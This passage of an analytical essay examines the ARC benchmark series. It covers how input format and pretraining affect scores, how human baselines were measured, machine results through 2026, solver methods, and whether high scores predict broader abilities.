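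The researchers also asked the models to state the rule behind each answer. When o3 received images and could write Python code to analyze them, it produced the correct grid on 29% of tasks but stated the intended rule on 40%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 6% and 24%. With images, grid accuracy therefore understated how often the models had understood the task.

When the grids were given as digits, the score overstated how often the models found the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the people's rules. One task required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the numerical value of their colors, and removed the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations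 but would hardly occur to someone looking at a picture, which doesn't show the numbers. Encoding green as 3 and magenta as 6 gives a model an ordering of the colors that is not among ARC's priors.

How the digits are written also affects the score. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine text formats and found that a poor choice reduced performance by roughly 10% relative to comma-separated values. Formats that list the coordinates of colored cells did much worse.

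One of the priors ARC assumes is the ability to see a group of cells as an object, and Chollet wrote that evaluators should treat systems with fewer priors as disadvantaged. A system that can't see the objects lacks something the test requires, but its low score isn't evidence that it learns badly. The score alone can't distinguish between these two problems. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the same visual task can expose a perception problem in one model and a reasoning problem in another.

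The results with images also matter less for official ARC scores than they might seem to. Beger and colleagues point out that nearly all ARC evaluations use digits, the format in which these models did far better. The greater concern about recent high scores is that models may find patterns in the digits unrelated to the intended rule.

### Models that have read much of the internet

Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Training on much of the internet exposes language models to text about geometry, arithmetic and puzzles, and to computer programs that rotate and mirror grids. Taken literally, his rule excludes all models trained this way, including o3 and the other commercial models that ARC Prize tests.

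Elsewhere in the paper, Chollet states the problem more narrowly, as built-in knowledge "about the task at hand". This version fits his formula better because the formula counts only relevant knowledge. However, a model's familiarity with programs that rotate grids would still be relevant.

Chollet and colleagues justify testing language models on ARC by stressing that, unlike many tests of these models, it needs no language or facts about the world, so broad knowledge should help little. Early results support them. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, while the best ARC scores stayed at around 34%. The same argument applies to people. Any adult who takes the test knows far more than ARC assumes, but this doesn't make the test unfair as long as the tasks don't draw on that extra knowledge.

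But the early record shows only that knowledge was not enough by itself. Knowledge might still help a model that can also reason about a new task, as later models can. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers created 1,600 new tasks and tested eight models pretrained on large amounts of text, along with two trained only on the generated tasks.

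| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best pretrained model (Qwen3.5-27B) | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, an earlier pretrained model | 10.5% |
| Weakest pretrained model (Qwen3-8B) | 4.0% |
| Two models trained from scratch | 17.6% and 7.4% |

Pretraining doesn't guarantee a good score, since three of the eight pretrained models did worse than the better of the two models trained from scratch. The best pretrained models still scored far higher than both models trained from scratch, even though those two had been trained on the same kind of task. Some of that lead may come from prior knowledge, but the models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't show how much.

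The best model was also uneven, solving 83% of test grids involving the center of something but only 33% of those involving counting. Pretraining may therefore give a model much more knowledge than ARC assumes in some areas and still leave it weak in one of the four areas that ARC takes for granted.

ARC Prize warns that if a system has extensive task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures the developer's cleverness. Keeping the test tasks semi-private doesn't remove this knowledge, and the organizers have found signs that leading models trained on a lot of ARC material. A high score from such a model is evidence that it can solve unfamiliar tasks, but by Chollet's rule it doesn't fairly compare the model's learning efficiency with people's.

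Small models without internet-scale pretraining avoid this problem, but they start with too little knowledge. In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) describe their small model as a "blank slate" without ARC's priors. They trained it on generated examples of ARC tasks to supply those priors. This kind of training makes it hard to separate the assumed knowledge from practice on the test itself.

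## Easy for people, hard for machines, and what a solution would show

Chollet wanted to measure machines against people, so ARC assumes only knowledge that people share. Some researchers reject that reference point. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a "universal" measure of intelligence for any agent. It adds up the agent's performance in every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale because he thinks intelligence exists only relative to some range of tasks.

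Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If researchers gave many people a set of sports tests, good runners would tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups too, and the results would reveal a general fitness factor. But even the fittest person couldn't live in the ocean or on Venus. Psychologists similarly find a general factor, called g, in the results of intelligence tests, but these tests contain only problems that people can do. So g doesn't show that human intelligence is universal. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, for example, and can hardly do shape-packing puzzles in four dimensions. Chollet expects that machines could generalize better than people do.

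This argument supports testing machines on human tasks, but those tasks need not be easy for ordinary people. They could include organic chemistry problems, for example. ARC's tasks are easy because Chollet wanted people to be able to solve them without special training. Such training would bring in the knowledge he meant to exclude.

### How easy people find the tasks

In 2019 there was little evidence that people found ARC easy. Three people with high IQs attempted the tasks without communicating, and each task was solved by at least one of them. This doesn't show that most people could solve the tasks. Chollet nevertheless wrote that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice, and he hoped to test a larger sample later. Chollet and colleagues reported that two people who took the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

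Two groups then tested workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, on the public tasks. Aysja Johnson and colleagues at New York University (2021) used 40 tasks, and their participants solved 84% on average. Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people across all 800 public tasks. They solved an average of 76% of the training tasks and 64% of the evaluation tasks, and 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person. Most people can therefore solve most ARC tasks, as Chollet had written, but the average person solves far fewer than his early testers did.

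For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers tested 407 people. They paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. Chollet and colleagues report that participants solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted from the final set of tasks. Any view of a task longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so the failures may include tasks people looked at and skipped.

The same paper concludes that people can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, because at least two testers solved each one. That is a much weaker standard than "easy", since a task that most people fail could still meet it. Between two and ten people attempted each task. If only 30% of people can solve a task and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 85%.

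When the organizers write that people can solve 100% of a benchmark, they mean people as a group, whereas a model's score is for a single test-taker. A model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is below the group's 100% but above the 66% success rate of individual attempts.

### How "hard for AI" became a design rule

In 2019, Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach ARC, but his list of goals for the benchmark doesn't mention making tasks hard for machines. He wanted a test that would work fairly for both people and machines.

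In his December 2024 post on o3, Chollet gave this difficulty a larger role, writing that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In the paper on ARC-AGI-2, he and his colleagues list "easy for humans, hard for AI" as a design guideline and present it as a principle carried over from ARC.

The guideline that tasks should be easy for people and hard for machines affected how the designers wrote them, for example to resist brute-force search. The designers describe screening tasks by testing them on people, and they did not remove tasks that a model had solved. But if designers target what current systems do badly, low scores at launch result partly from that choice. Those scores show that a weakness exists, but not how long it will last.

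### Machine scores from 2020 to 2026

The table gives the main results. Contest entries and commercial models took different hidden sets, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| Date | System | ARC | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first contest | 20% | | |
| Late 2024 | Best entry in that year's contest | 55.5% | | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 preview | 76% or 88% | | |
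| December 2025 | Winner of the 2025 contest | | 24% | |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | | | 0.43% |
| November–December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% or 100% |
| December 2026 | Winner of the 2026 contest | | 91.25% | |

The two o3 scores came from using different amounts of computing power, at an estimated cost of $200 and $20,000 per task. According to Chollet and colleagues, the higher score was the first to pass ARC's nominal human baseline. ARC Prize reports that the winner of the 2025 contest spent about $0.20 per task, though on the harder benchmark and with a much lower score.

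The 2026 contest results came out on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. The top models have almost no room left to improve on ARC, where ten entries on ARC Prize's leaderboard share a score of 98.5%.

GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the result depends heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how similar changes helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

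The adapter is arguably closer to how people play, since a person doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard setup makes it easier to compare companies' models on equal terms. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%.

### The solver Chollet sketched and the methods that worked

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a solver might use program synthesis. His sketch had four steps:

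1. Developers write a small programming language whose building blocks express Core Knowledge, such as finding objects, counting them or reflecting a shape.
2. For each task, the solver generates programs in this language that turn the demonstration inputs into their outputs, and reuses pieces that worked on earlier tasks.
3. It ranks the candidates by simplicity or by how likely they are to be right, which it can learn from solutions to the training tasks.
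4. It runs the best three on the test input, one for each allowed trial.

Chollet did not expect the simplest program that fit the demonstrations to be reliably correct, so the third step allows for a learned ranking. He thought that creating the language was critical to progress on general AI.

The brute-force programs that won in 2020 resembled this plan, but they searched without learning which pieces were promising. AlexNot, a solver with no neural network, is a closer match. Case and Danger built it to find out how far symbolic methods could go, and they describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It uses pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge and searches for programs that compress a task's grids into short descriptions. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks for $0.000035 per task. A combination of AlexNot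 and the 2025 contest winner, a neural system, scored 31.53% in the contest, compared with 24% for the neural system in 2025. The symbolic part evidently helped, but it was far from sufficient.

Most methods that did better dropped the hand-built language. The 2024 contest winners used test-time training on a neural network, so their system never had to write out a rule as a program. Other systems still searched for programs but had a language model write them in Python instead. One of these, SOAR, trained its language model on the results of its own searches and solved 52% of ARC's public evaluation tasks. It won second prize for papers in *ARC Prize 2025*.

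By late 2025, many leading systems worked by repeatedly correcting their answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one from the company Poetiq that combines several language models to propose a solution, evaluate it and revise it before giving a final answer. This keeps a central part of Chollet's plan, which is to propose candidate rules and test them against the demonstrations. In December 2024, Chollet guessed that OpenAI's o3 searched over programs written in natural language, though the company had not published how it worked.

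A later model came closer to the first step of the sketch without help from programmers. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that the model described how unfamiliar games worked in logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. So Chollet was largely right that searching for explicit rules would be useful, but developers did not have to build the language for those rules by hand.

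### What a high score predicts

Chollet predicted that a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI, using only a handful of demonstrations, to do any of a wide range of tasks that normally require human fluid intelligence. An office worker might, for example, show such a system three corrected invoices and have it correct the rest.

Chollet gave two reasons to expect a program that solved ARC to be useful for other tasks too. People who do well on IQ tests, which resemble ARC, also tend to do well on other cognitive tasks. And a solver that started from the same Core Knowledge as people should be useful for roughly the same range of problems.

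The first reason is open to Chollet's own objection about chess, that a score may not show the same thing about a machine as it does about a person. He could reply that ARC, unlike chess, tests the learning of new tasks, but that is true only if a system can't score well through shortcuts. The second reason doesn't apply to most of the successful systems, since they did not start from Core Knowledge.

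Chollet called these claims "highly speculative" and wrote that they might prove entirely wrong, especially if ARC turned out to have unforeseen shortcuts. He also said he had not established ARC's validity, meaning how well a score predicts performance outside the test. He proposed large studies of people and, once AI solvers existed, studies of how well the solvers' scores matched their practical usefulness.

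The version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored 53% on ARC but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format and assumes the same knowledge. Its moderately good score on ARC was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on harder tasks of the same kind.

High ARC scores also fail to predict how well a model learns an unfamiliar game. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, two models have identical scores on ARC and similar ones on ARC-AGI-2:

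| | ARC | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Different setups might explain part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3. But even if Inkling's score tripled, as OpenAI's did with its new settings, it would still be below 8%.

A low score can also mislead. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was doing poorly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. A change in settings raised its score substantially, so the original result partly measured the limits the software placed on the model's memory.

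The human evidence is also ambiguous. If ARC-AGI-2 predicted success at other cognitive tasks, as IQ tests do, one might expect people's scores to be at least weakly related to their occupation or mathematical background. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship, but they relied on participants' descriptions of their own backgrounds, which are a crude measure.

The prediction looks better if one considers only the strongest models. In late 2026 the systems near the top of all three benchmarks could also write software, do research mathematics and learn many tasks from a few examples. According to Faisal, the organizers argue that proofs such as that of the Riemann hypothesis draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including planning and exploration. But these models were trained broadly and improved at many things at once, so scores on almost any difficult test would have risen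 along with their usefulness. The organizers offer an analogy rather than the statistical comparison Chollet had asked for.

### Whether the target keeps moving

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3's result, and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Now that leading models score near the maximum on both, the organizers are working on ARC-AGI-4. People could make an old complaint about AI's critics here, that they raise the standard whenever a machine meets it.

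The dates mostly support the organizers. In 2019 Chollet called ARC "a work in progress, not a definitive solution", listed its weaknesses and planned to add tasks. He and colleagues began developing ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and started testing people on it in November 2024, a month before the o3 result, so they had decided to replace ARC while machines were still doing badly on it.

In his post on o3, Chollet wrote that passing ARC did not mean achieving AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He thought ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to below 30%, while a smart person could still score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored far below 30%. His estimate for smart people is harder to check, because the 66% human score from later tests covers people of all abilities.

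The critics have a better case about what success would mean. In 2019 Chollet thought that a human-level solver would have close to the range of human thinking. When o3 passed the nominal human baseline five years later, he emphasized what it still couldn't do. His 2019 caveat about shortcuts makes the two positions compatible, but it also makes the prediction hard to refute, because he can attribute any high score by a system without broad abilities to a shortcut. To avoid this, he would have had to specify in advance what a solver should be able to do outside ARC.

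The organizers' language also encourages people to treat solving the benchmark as proof of AGI. They added "AGI" to its name, and they list accelerating the discovery of AGI among the goals of the ARC Prize contest.

Under the criterion Chollet gave in December 2024, the ARC series would end when its organizers could no longer find tasks that ordinary people can do and AI can't. No single benchmark can show that this point has arrived, since someone might still think of another such task. A low starting score on a new benchmark doesn't show that the point is far away either. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, which its creators took as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability, according to The Decoder. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

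ARC-AGI-3 also carries out an idea from the original paper. Chollet considered ARC's format too limited because people usually solve real problems by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. He suggested letting the test-taker request new inputs for a task and receive feedback on each answer until it reliably answered correctly. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed, which is closer to his definition of intelligence than the number of tasks solved. He also proposed testing game-playing systems on games that the systems' developers had not seen.

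ARC-AGI-3 combines these ideas and also does not tell the player the goal of the game. It measures efficiency by the number of moves, and ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The organizers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of only applying known ones. This would depart further from the 2019 rationale than the interactive format did. Chollet chose tasks that people could solve without training, but it isn't obvious that most people can invent something new on request.
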